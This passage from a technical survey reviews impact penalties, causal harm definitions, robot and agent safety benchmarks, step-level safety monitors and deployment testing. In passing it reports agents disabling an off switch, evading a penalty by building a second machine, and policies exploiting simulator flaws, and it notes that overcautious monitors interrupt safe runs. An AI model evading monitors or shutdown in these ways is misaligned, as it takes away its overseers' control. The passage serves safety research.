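It also removes the incentive to clean up. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. A penalty that includes future effects counts the broken vase when the robot opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty. If the penalty counts changes in either direction, closing the door adds to it, because doing so again changes what will happen to the vase.

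The robot should undo changes that were only a means to its goal, such as opening the door, and keep those that were the purpose of the task, such as rescuing the vase. Lindner and colleagues found no baseline that separates the two. They suggest using a causal diagram of the task to identify what follows from reaching the goal, and forbidding the robot to interfere with it, but they know how to do this only for tasks with a definite goal state.

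In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider a compromise in which the robot chooses a plan of several steps and compares it with doing nothing from the start of that plan. If opening and closing the door belong to the same plan, the robot has a reason to close it. It has no reason to reverse changes from months ago, which people may now rely on. But the tank problem recurs because each new plan starts from a fresh baseline. If each plan is ten steps long, the robot uses 9.6 per cent of the remaining water per plan.

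### Relative reachability and attainable utility

For the tank, litres are a natural measure of difference. A general measure has to work when the designer doesn't know in advance what will change. One approach is to ask which states the machine can still reach. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state *y* from a state *x* as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

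where *N* is the number of steps that the policy π needs to get from *x* to *y*. If γr is below 1, states that take longer to reach count for less. If it is exactly 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters.

The simplest measure is 1 − *R*(*s*; *s*′), the unreachability of the baseline. It doesn't distinguish small damage from large. Once the robot has broken one vase, the baseline is unreachable and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking 99 more doesn't increase the penalty.

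Relative reachability looks at all the states in the set *S* instead, and averages the loss:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S}\max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\, 0\big)$$

If nobody can refill the tank, using 63 per cent of the water makes 63 per cent of the possible water levels unreachable, and the penalty is 0.63. The penalty is zero if someone can refill it and γr is 1.

The measure is less satisfactory for separate objects. Ten vases that can each be whole or broken have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Breaking the first vase puts half of these out of reach and incurs a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. The penalty for each new break therefore shrinks as the damage accumulates, which is the opposite of what is needed to limit cumulative harm. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving some states more weight than others, which could correct the problem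 if the right weights were known.

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed a related measure, attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of *n* auxiliary goals, which need not have anything to do with the task, and asks how much an action changes the machine's ability to achieve them. Naiff and Goel give it in this form:

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}$$

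*Q*i(*s*, *a*) is the best total reward the machine could get for goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued only that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, so this is a latest-action baseline. Suppose there are ten vases, each with an auxiliary goal of keeping it whole. Breaking the first vase then adds a penalty of 0.1, the second 0.11 and the last 1, because the formula divides by what the machine can still achieve. The penalty per vase now rises as damage builds up, but the designer has to anticipate the vases to write goals for them.

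Unlike relative reachability, this version also penalises gains in ability, to discourage a machine from acquiring resources or control that it doesn't need. Naiff and Goel report that a machine can still gain influence without a penalty by building a second, independent machine, because the measure covers only what the first machine itself can do.

Measures of this kind don't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a controller for a chemical plant that is penalised according to the mass of its waste. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger mass of oxygen. Raising β doesn't help, because it only makes the controller shut the plant down.

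### What the gridworld experiments found

Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines and measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds where a program moves between squares. They trained each program for 10,000 runs and repeated every experiment 20 times. In the sushi test, a dish moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, and the program should reach its goal without taking the dish. In the box test, the program has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, but a slightly longer route avoids this.

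| Test and fault | Starting state | Never having acted | Not taking the latest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: takes the customer's dish | relative reachability and attainable utility fail | all pass | all pass |
| Vase: puts it back on the belt | all pass | five of eight versions fail, one sometimes | all pass |
| Box: pushes it into the corner | only unreachability fails | only unreachability fails | only unreachability fails |

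Combining the latest-action baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility gave the best results. Relative reachability also passed with the never-acted baseline if γr was 1 and the measure counted only losses. Under those settings, the program has no penalty to offset after taking the vase off the belt, because it could put the vase back.

These results are weaker evidence for penalties than they look. A program with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test, so those tests mainly show which penalties create new problems. The box test was the only one in which a penalty prevented damage that the program would otherwise have done. Krakovna and colleagues also picked β separately for each penalty and test, using a score for the desired behaviour that the program had no access to. A designer who had such a score for the real world would have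 little need for an impact penalty. Lindner and colleagues warn that as a designer lowers β to get useful behaviour, the machine can go directly from doing nothing to being unsafe.

A fourth test included an off switch. With the never-acted baseline, programs penalised only for losses (by relative reachability with γr = 1, or by either measure with γr = 0.99) could disable the switch, while those penalised for any difference did not. But penalising gains too makes it harder for a machine to do anything beneficial.

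### Looking ahead for delayed effects

The latest-action baseline passed these tests only with an addition, because on its own it can miss delayed harm. Suppose a robot puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would no longer save it, so the damage is not attributed to any step.

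The remedy is a rollout, a simulation of what follows. The designer simulates the future twice, once from the actual state and once from the baseline, with the robot doing nothing from then on in both. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over the whole future:

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big)$$

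Here *V* is the quantity the impact measure evaluates, such as the reachability of some state, and the superscript means the robot has done nothing since step *t*. The penalty compares the rollout values of the actual state and the baseline.

If *V* is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 after it breaks, an action that breaks the vase *k* steps later gets a penalty of γ^*k*. Discounting therefore understates late harm, as it does in a harm budget.

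The assumption that the robot then does nothing also causes problems. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a robot that jumps. The rollout includes the jump but no preparation for landing, so it predicts a fall that was never part of the robot's plan. They recommend simulating the robot's real policy instead. The method also needs a good model of the surroundings, and Krakovna and colleagues gave their programs a perfect one.

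### When step penalties add up to the final change

A designer who can't use the never-acted baseline directly might hope that small penalties, added over the run, will come to the same thing. For one kind of penalty they do. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal that charges only for the change in deviation from one step to the next. If *d*t is the distance between the actual state and the baseline at step *t*, the total over *T* steps is

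$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t\big) = \gamma^T d_T - d_0$$

Every *d* between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which is called telescoping. The run starts at the baseline, so *d*₀ is zero and only the final deviation counts. Without discounting, the robot at the tank is penalised for 634 litres, whether it takes them in 100 steps or 10,000.

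This cancellation requires using a single baseline for the whole run and subtracting from the accumulated penalty whenever the deviation shrinks. The subtraction gives a robot a reason to close a front door it has opened, but also to reopen a leak it has just plugged.

Penalties against the latest-action baseline never give refunds, and the baseline moves at every step. For the tank, they still add up to exactly 634 litres, because water that the robot has taken stays out of the tank and the robot never puts any back. In general they don't add up to the final change, and the fading-effect model shows by how much they miss. Suppose there are 100 commands of one unit each, and *a* is again the fraction of the effect that remains after each step:

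| *a* | Sum of the step penalties | Final difference from never having acted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | just under 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 100 | 170 |

The sum of the penalties is too high for an effect that fades and too low for one that grows by itself, such as a crack in a wall. Rollouts can capture some of that growth, depending on how much weight it keeps after discounting. The sum is also too high when a robot repeatedly undoes its own actions. If a robot takes a litre out and puts it back 50 times, it has changed nothing overall, but its penalties add up to at least 50 litres.

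The division in the attainable utility formula also distorts the sum. If the auxiliary goal is to have as much water as possible, the penalty is about 1 per cent at every step, however little water is left. After 100 steps the penalties add up to 100 per cent, although more than a third of the water remains.

Even a correct sum doesn't limit the impact. If the robot gains two points and loses one for each litre, it will continue until the tank is almost empty. The designer has to cap the sum to stop it, as with any other harm budget.

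### When doing nothing is dangerous

Using inaction as the baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe. It usually is for a robot that washes floors, but not for a car on a bend. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres a second on a bend with a radius of 200 metres, and "nothing" means straightening the wheels. The car is 1 metre off its path after one second and 4 metres off after two, which puts it in the next lane or the ditch.

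If the baseline is a crash, anything less bad looks harmless. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the car would get no penalty for spilling its passenger's coffee, since the coffee would have spilled in the crash. A baseline in which the system never acted may be no better. Lindner and colleagues observe that if the system takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving when the run begins.

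Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the baseline policy for a vehicle, but nobody has a general method for finding such baselines. Lindner and colleagues propose having experts design a safe baseline policy for each task, though they consider this slow and not always feasible. They regard the problem as unsolved for machines that need continuous control.

A car with a safety filter could use the filter's backup action, such as braking to a stop in the lane, as its baseline. This is a much better baseline than letting go of the wheel, but it makes the rest of the journey count as impact, and a sudden stop in fast traffic is itself dangerous. The designer would have to judge what the car should normally do, a kind of judgement that impact measures were meant to avoid.

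### Causal definitions of harm

Impact measures count changes to the world, whether or not anyone is worse off. Another group of researchers has tried to define harm to a person, and they also need something to compare it with. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. They illustrate the idea with a disease that kills half of all untreated patients:

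| | Effect | Patients who recover | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | cures 60%, does nothing for 40% | 80% | none |
| Treatment 2 | cures 80%, kills 20% | 80% | 10% |

Recovery rates can't separate the two treatments, yet doctors prefer the first. Half of the patients killed by Treatment 2 would have lived without it, and those are the patients it harms. In general, the harm of an action *a* in circumstances *x* with outcome *y* is

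$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P\big(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y\big)\,\max\big\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\big\}$$

Here *ā* is the default action, *y** is an outcome it might have had, and *U* is how well off the person is. The maximum prevents benefits from cancelling harms. Of all patients, Treatment 2 saves 40 per cent who would otherwise have died and kills 10 per cent who would otherwise have lived. The formula counts these separately instead of combining them into a net gain of 30 percentage points.

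Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to the default. If it is no treatment, a doctor who turns every patient away harms nobody. They replace the default action with a default level of well-being *d*, which a person can reasonably expect. If an action leads to outcome *o*, and an alternative would have led to *o*′, the harm is

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d,\,u(o')) - u(o)\big)$$

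where *u* is the person's well-being. They consider every alternative, not just one, and take the largest result, provided that the action caused the outcome. If patients can expect a cure, Treatment 2 harms the full 20 per cent whom it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because 20 per cent of patients die after it and Treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of those.

This handles the car on the bend better, since a passenger can expect to arrive with the coffee still in the cup. But someone has to decide what each person may expect.

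Both definitions are easiest to apply to single actions. In a long run, asking what would have happened without one action can fail to identify a cause. Suppose the fire brigade needs 400 litres in the tank, but only 366 are left after the robot has taken 100 steps. If the robot had skipped any one step, there would have been 370, which is still too little, so a check that examines the steps one at a time would not identify any of them as a cause. If it had skipped any nine, there would have been 401. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use allows several actions to be a cause together, so it can cover a group of steps.

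### Adding up many small harms

Beckers and colleagues think that combining harms in the obvious way, by multiplying each one by its probability and adding the results, often conflicts with people's judgement. One of their examples is a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit. If a death counts as a loss of a million and a slower trip as a loss of 0.1, the slower car has the lower expected harm, but people prefer the faster one even when they know the figures.

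To match such preferences, Beckers and colleagues pass each probability through a weighting function before adding. The function may treat a probability of one in two million as zero, because in drivers' everyday experience trips don't end in death. It may also exaggerate a small probability, as people did when they avoided flying after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

This is plausible as a description of car buyers but would be a poor rule for a designer. Over ten million trips, the faster car kills about ten people and the slower one about five, but with a weight of zero both figures count as zero. A designer who applied such a weight to every control step could reduce any calculated risk to zero by making the steps short enough.

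Beckers and colleagues apply the same method to a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people think that one early death is worse than any number of moderate headaches, but if harms add up, enough headaches must outweigh a death. They also suggest adding a fixed penalty when a policy harms some identifiable group, or even a single individual, much more than the average person. For a robot, this penalty would distinguish fifty bumps to one worker from one bump each to fifty workers, which a plain sum treats as equal.

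### Policies with a controlled harm rate

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) extends counterfactual harm to sequences of decisions. At each step, the harm rate is the probability that the chosen action turns out worse for this individual than a reference action would have. The method subtracts a weighted harm rate from each step's outcome and trains a policy to maximise the discounted total. With the right weight, this is equivalent to capping the total harm rate over the run.

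Nobody sees the same person's outcome under both the treatment and the reference. Suppose the treatment is better by 1 unit on average, and both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a person's two outcomes are uncorrelated, the treatment harms 24 per cent of people. With a correlation of 0.5 it harms 16 per cent, and with a perfect correlation it harms nobody. The data look the same in all three cases, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations.

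The method was tested on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 months of records. A policy trained only for good outcomes had an estimated harm rate of 27 per cent. The method's policies reduced that rate to between 6.5 and 13 per cent, depending on the weight and the assumed correlation, but the outcome score fell from 6.1 to between 4.9 and 5.7.

Their proof limits how far the learned policy's total harm rate can be from that of the ideal policy for the chosen weight. If the ideal policy does a lot of harm, the learned one may too. They also judge each action only by the outcome of its own step, so a drug that helps every month while slowly damaging the liver would have a low harm rate until the damage showed, and by then the reference action might do no better.

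### Limiting the number of actions

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes to do without baselines. He is concerned with AI agents that might cause a global catastrophe, and argues that nobody can define or observe the relevant state of the world well enough to measure an agent's impact on it. An agent's own actions are easy to record, so he would cap the number it may take in a row before a person has to step in. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators would allow sequences of *T*.

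A developer would have to describe the permitted actions, state the cap and how actions count towards it, and supply evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The agent could count its own actions and shut down at the limit.

Osogami concedes that length does not directly measure risk, since a long sequence can be harmless. He claims only that longer sequences make more dangerous outcomes possible. The effect of a cap also depends on what developers count as an action. A Franka arm reaches a cap of 1,000 in one second if each motor command counts, but a robot might take months if each delivery counts. He has no solution for several agents that each stay within their caps but whose effects happen to combine.

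Raising the cap from *T* − 1 to *T* steps is open to the same objection as the latest-action baseline. At the tank, 60 steps are hardly different from 59, and 61 are hardly different from 60, so a regulator who always compares with the previous cap may never find a reason to stop raising it. The inspector must also look at the total water used. With a cap of ten, the robot uses less than a tenth of the remaining water between inspections, so an inspector who checks only the last ten steps could approve every batch until the tank is nearly dry.

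## Testing whole plans before deployment

A sequence of actions can do harm even when it stays under a cap on the number of actions. To find harmful sequences, engineers can run the machine through complete tasks, usually in a simulator, and score each run from start to finish. They need these tests most when a language model chooses high-level actions such as "pick up the pan", or when a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion. These machines make their plans as they operate, so nobody can review every plan beforehand.

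### The apple and the dirty plate

Suppose a household robot is allowed to open cabinets, take out plates, wipe them and put food on them. Someone asks it to serve an apple on a plate, but the only plate in the cabinet is dirty. Nobody comes to harm if the robot wipes the plate before adding the apple, but if it wipes the plate afterwards, the apple has already touched the dirt.

A robot can wash a dirty plate before or after putting an apple on it. Both runs use only permitted actions and end with an apple on a clean plate, so neither a list of permitted actions nor a check of the final state can tell them apart. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue for attaching each safety condition to a moment in the run. The plate must be clean before the apple touches it, and a stove must be off after the cooking is done. The robot also can't see the dirt until it opens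 the cabinet, so testers have to run the plan instead of just reading it.

The benchmark has 161 simulated household tasks with 388 such conditions. No model completed more than 40 per cent of the tasks safely. One of the better ones, InternVL3-78B, completed 71 per cent of the tasks but only 32 per cent safely. It met 82 per cent of the conditions that applied after a risky action and 18 per cent of those that applied before one. Prompting the models to list the risks before planning improved safety by 9.3 per cent on average but lowered task success by 9.4 per cent.

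*SafetyALFRED* (2026) uses a simpler rule. Whenever the state meets one of six hazard conditions, the robot must take a predefined corrective action until the condition no longer holds. The rule deals with hazards already in the room, provided the designer has listed them.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between judging whether a single action is safe and planning a whole task safely. In the first part of the test, a model classifies one action as safe or unsafe, given a description of the room. In the second, it plans one of 243 household tasks in a room with about 12 potential hazards. To heat a slice of potato, for example, it may have to take a metal spoon out of the microwave, avoid a metal plate and an expired potato, and switch everything off afterwards. A simulator checks every action before carrying it out, and then checks the final state.

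Gemini-3-pro recognised 99 per cent of the unsafe single actions but completed only 78 per cent of the tasks safely. The other eight models each completed less than 65 per cent safely. Repetition explains some of the gap between Gemini-3-pro's two scores. If a model avoided each of 12 hazards independently with a probability of 99.2 per cent, it would avoid all of them in 91 per cent of tasks. The rest of the gap probably has other causes. The single-action test shows the model which action to judge, whereas a planner has to notice the hazard while planning the rest of the task. Gemini-3-pro also wrongly rejected 23 per cent of the safe actions, so its 99 per cent score may partly reflect a tendency to label actions unsafe. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

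### Scoring how close a run comes to harm

A vision-language-action model can move a robot slightly too close to an object, use slightly too much force or expose something to slightly too much heat. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 66 simulated tabletop tasks. These are ordinary manipulation tasks with added hot cookware, fragile objects, forbidden zones near the table's edge, or conditions such as steadying a container before pouring from it.

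During a run, the simulator tracks several safety scores, which Lyu and colleagues call channels. These cover contact force, distance from heat, clearance from obstacles, the distance between the robot's two arms, and the order of actions. Each score *q* is a margin. For a hot pan, it is the distance to the pan minus the smallest permitted distance. Below zero, the run has a violation. Between zero and a second threshold ε, the robot is in a warning zone. The cumulative cost of a run adds up how far each score falls below its ε:

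$$CC = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k\big(\max(0,\ \varepsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big)$$

Here *k* numbers the channels, *w* is a channel's weight, and *g* is a function that makes deeper intrusions cost more. The exposure time counts the steps on which at least one score is below its threshold:

$$RET = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{for some } k:\ q_k(s_t) < \varepsilon_k\big]$$

Suppose the arm must stay 5 centimetres from the pan, the warning zone extends 3 centimetres further, and *g* leaves its input unchanged. A run that spends 40 steps at 7 centimetres totals 40 × 1 = 40, and a run that spends 20 steps at 6 centimetres totals 20 × 2 = 40. The runs differ in exposure time, which is 40 steps for the first and 20 for the second.

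The cost can also rank runs badly. On this scale, an arm that touches the pan for a single step has a cost of only 8, while the run that never came closer than 7 centimetres has a cost of 40. If *g* squares its input, the cost of the touch rises to 64 and the other run stays at 40. Designers therefore must choose *g* carefully, and Lyu and colleagues report violations separately from the cost.

They add more channels for side effects, such as touching protected objects, pushing bystander objects too far, or spilling from a container. Unlike a general impact measure, these channels cover only what the designer thought to protect.

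Four models completed the full test in the simulator, with 50 runs for each task and setting. OpenVLA-oft builds on a model pretrained on images and text. RDT and DP generate motion by diffusion, which gradually turns random noise into a movement, and ACT copies demonstrations.

| Model | Success, no violation | Success with a violation | Failure, no violation | Failure with a violation | Cumulative cost (normalised) |
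|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% | 0.18 |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% | 0.29 |
| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% | 0.34 |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% | 0.39 |

The weakest model, ACT, did the most damage even though it achieved the least. More than a third of its successes and more than half of its failures included a violation, compared with an eighth of OpenVLA-oft's successes. Both models had the most trouble with heat and the least with the order of actions. The ordering result doesn't contradict the results with the dirty plate, because many of the ordering conditions here, such as opening something before putting an object in it, are ones the robot has to meet anyway to finish the task.

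Lyu and colleagues also varied the conditions in ten of the tasks. Tighter layouts and poorer views made the models much less safe, while ordinary rewording of the instruction made little difference.

### Why a successful run can be a near miss

In one run, a robot completed its task of lifting a pot but spent about 62 per cent of its steps in a warning zone or beyond. It was too close to a boundary for 60 per cent of the run, and briefly crossed it, and was too close to a hot area for 40 per cent. A test that checked only whether the robot lifted the pot would have counted the run as a success.

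Success depends on where the pot ends up, and the shortest path there may pass right beside something hot. If a model learns only to finish the task, nothing in its training favours a detour. In the simulator, passing this close has no consequence as long as the motion goes as intended. On a real robot, a worn joint or a slightly wrong position estimate can use up the remaining margin. If each step in the warning zone had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident, independently of the others, 62 such steps would have a 6 per cent chance of at least one.

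That probability is invented and can't be calculated from the exposure time. Widening the warning zone makes every run look more exposed without changing the danger. Lyu and colleagues give exposure times only for this one run and rank the models by cumulative cost. Exposure time is most useful for comparing two controllers on the same task with the same thresholds.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

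Once an engineer knows that a run was harmful, they need to find the step that caused the harm. Researchers have studied this mostly with software agents, which are language models that send emails, book hotels or transfer money by calling other programs.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 records of such runs, averaging 24 steps. Nobody attacks or misleads the agent in any of them. In one, a hotel address lookup fails, and the agent gives the user an address anyway. In the paper's opening example, an agent asked to reschedule a meeting doesn't confirm the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong person. A language model made most of the harmful runs by inserting one to three errors into a safe run and rewriting the rest to fit. Sixty of the 596 runs, half of them harmful, are reconstructions based on audits of real office agents.

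They asked people and language models to find the harmful runs, then the harmful steps, and then the kind of error. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one number. A perfect score is 100.

| Task | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell harmful runs from safe ones | 91 | 80 |
| Find the harmful steps | 90 | 59 |
| Find them and name one of 5 kinds of error | 82 | 46 |
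| Find them and name one of 12 kinds of error | 73 | 36 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the first three tasks and was within a point of the best score on the fourth. An answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct, which is generous in runs of this length. The models often detected that something had gone wrong but could not locate it, so an engineer who relied on them might fix the wrong step.

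They did even worse on unfinished runs, which a monitor has to classify if it works while the agent is acting. Wang and colleagues cut each harmful run off just after its first harmful action and mixed these with an equal number of cut-off safe runs. The best score fell to 64. Every general-purpose model missed at least 55 per cent of the harmful runs. Two versions of AgentDoG, a specialised monitor, caught more than 90 per cent but also flagged most of the safe runs.

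Three people independently reviewed 1,147 candidate runs, and Wang and colleagues kept only those that all three accepted. Pairs of reviewers agreed 81 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they often disagreed. Excluding the disputed runs makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real life. The reviewers accepted or rejected each run as a whole, so their agreement doesn't show that they would have picked the same harmful step. The human scores in the table are better evidence of that, though they come from people who had trained alongside the reviewers.

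### The first warning and the last chance

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor that reviews each action before the agent carries it out and answers "continue", "ask" or "stop". For every harmful run in the training data, they mark three steps:

1. the first action that gives a visible warning
2. the first action that is itself unsafe
3. the first action that does irreversible harm, which is also the last one worth stopping

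Suppose the three steps are the office agent picking the wrong person from the address book, attaching the private notes to a message to that person, and sending it. In training, the monitor earns points for continuing before the first step. Between the first and second steps it earns points mainly for asking, and from the second step to the third it earns them for stopping. It loses points for raising an alarm before the first warning, because that would interrupt harmless work.

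Gu and colleagues tested two sizes of the monitor on about 4,000 recorded runs and compared them with other monitors and general-purpose models:

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, larger version | 22% | 75% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 28% | 80% |
| StepGuard | 33% | 79% |
| ShieldAgent | 5% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 83% |

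ShieldAgent lets very little harm through because it interrupts almost two-thirds of the safe runs. The larger StepSafe interrupts a quarter of them. At StepSafe's rate, a household robot would stop needlessly about five times in 20 safe tasks, and its owner might soon switch the monitor off.

In 30 per cent of harmful runs, the smaller version first intervened at the irreversible action. It intervened one action early in 29 per cent and two or more actions early in 20 per cent. In the remaining 21 per cent, it intervened too late or never. Gu and colleagues also paired harmful and safe runs of the same task, and the smaller version judged both runs correctly in 76 per cent of the pairs.

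A language model proposed the labels for the three steps. A second model, given the same evidence, accepted, revised or rejected each label. Software then checked the format and searched the record for every quotation. Gu and colleagues mention no human reviewers in describing these checks. Two language models may miss the same errors, so this is weaker support than HINTBench's review by three people.

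They did test the labels in another way, by comparing each monitor's score on timing with its score on simply detecting harmful runs. If the labels placed the irreversible step too early, many useful interventions would count as too late, and the timing scores would be much lower. For most monitors, the two scores were nearly the same. But this comparison can't detect labels that come too late. If every label were at the end of the run, every intervention would count as timely and the two scores would match.

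### What carries over to robots

These kinds of error apply well to robots. A robot can skip a check, do more than its owner asked, or continue as if it had grasped a cup that it dropped. An engineer can also mark the first warning and the last chance to intervene in a robot's run, and test a monitor on runs cut off partway through.

The last chance to intervene is harder to place for a moving machine, though, because it has momentum. An email agent can wait while a monitor checks the email, and nothing changes until the agent sends it. For the car that drives towards a wall at 20 metres a second, the irreversible step is the one that leaves less than 25 metres to brake, more than a second before the crash. The email agent can also simply stop, whereas a robot holding a pan of hot oil needs a safe way to stop.

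StepSafe can write up to 2,048 tokens (word fragments) before each verdict. That delay may be acceptable before a step like "pick up the pan", but not when checking motion 33 times a second. A monitor like this can check the high-level plan, but the motion needs a faster safety filter.

A robot's record is also less reliable than a software agent's. A software agent's log contains the exact text of each command and reply, but a robot's log may record that a pan is on the stove when it is half off the edge. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) warns that in a home, a small error in perception or movement can cause serious damage or injury. Tests based on written records would not catch such errors, and CAPSafe gives its models a perfect description of the room. Robots are also rare in the training data. Of the 512 pairs of runs that Gu and colleagues generated to fill gaps, 26 concern robots or other physical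 control.

A robot that plans with a language model therefore needs at least two kinds of test. Written records can show whether it chooses the right actions in the right order, but measuring cost and exposure requires a physical simulation or a real robot.

### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

Suppose a robot passes every test without a single failure. The strength of this evidence depends on how long the tests lasted. If the robot fails in any given hour with probability *p*, and the hours are independent, its chance of getting through *m* hours without a failure is

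$$(1-p)^m \approx e^{-pm}$$

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, the engineer needs a test that a robot with that rate would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

$$e^{-pm} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

Supporting a claimed rate of one failure in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure. Ten robots working eight hours a day would need 375 days. If one of them fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours. Even a robot that fails on average only once in 100,000 hours has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000.

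Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a system with failure probability *p* has at least a 13.5 per cent chance of no failures in 1/*p* trials, as long as *p* is below 0.1. For small *p*, the chance is about 37 per cent. Their figure of 30 billion miles for testing a rate of one death in a billion hours corresponds to 1/*p* hours at 30 miles an hour. That distance is therefore a minimum, since a car with that death rate would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing it without a death. For 95 per cent confidence, the car would have to drive about 90 billion miles without a death.

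Benchmarks are far too small for claims of this kind. A robot with no violations in 50 runs of a task could still have a violation rate of 5.8 per cent. A total of 3,300 clean runs, 50 on each of the 66 tabletop tasks, would support a claim that the rate is below about one in 1,100, but only for that mix of tasks.

The calculation also assumes that conditions during testing resemble those in use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car can easily accumulate miles on empty roads. Prashant and Easwaran, who bound the probability of a violation by sampling whole runs, assume that the sampled runs are representative of those in use, and they call this assumption trivial. It may hold for a machine in a fenced cell, but a robot tested in tidy kitchens will also have to work in cluttered ones.

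Engineers can collect data faster by counting near misses, such as when a safety driver has to take over from a self-driving car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that the relation between near misses and accidents holds for the rare, difficult cases. The same doubt applies to exposure time, because a robot may spend hours too close to the stove without an accident and then cause its only serious injury where no warning zone applied.

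### When a simulator misleads

A simulator can easily produce billions of miles of driving, but somebody has to show that it matches reality. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why similar failure rates for one policy in simulation and on the road don't guarantee a match for a new policy. Suppose the new policy makes an odd manoeuvre once in 100 million hours, and this confuses human drivers and causes a crash. If the simulated drivers don't react as people would, the crash won't occur in the simulation. The old policy never made the manoeuvre, so comparing its failure rates couldn't have exposed the error.

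The same can happen in a kitchen, and at much higher rates. Suppose a robot lifts pans from the worktop to the stove and drops 1 per cent of them, both in reality and in the simulator. An engineer then trains a faster policy that slides the pans across. The real worktop has a raised joint that catches one pan in ten, but the simulated one is flat because nobody needed to model the joint while the robot was lifting the pans. The simulator may therefore still report 1 per cent.

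Training can make this worse, because a policy trained in the simulator tends to learn whatever earns reward there, including behavior that works only because the simulator is wrong. The new policy may have learned to slide pans only because the simulated worktop is flat.

The remedy is to compare the simulator with reality for each new policy, especially in situations that the old policy never reached. A few hundred real runs would reveal the raised joint, but not an error that matters once in 100 million hours. For rates that low, a simulator can't replace the missing test miles. It is still useful for finding faults, because an engineer can reproduce a simulated failure on the real machine and fix it.

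## Tracking cumulative harm in deployed vehicles

Some faults appear only after a machine enters service, because they arise only from a rare series of events or when many machines are in one place. The best-documented cases involve robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a driver. In one case, a car did further harm by carrying out a manoeuvre that its designers had meant as the safe response. In others, several cars blocked the streets together even though each was behaving cautiously.

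### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, drove through an intersection in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the intersection. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from lawyers and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The times below are in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her.

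| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
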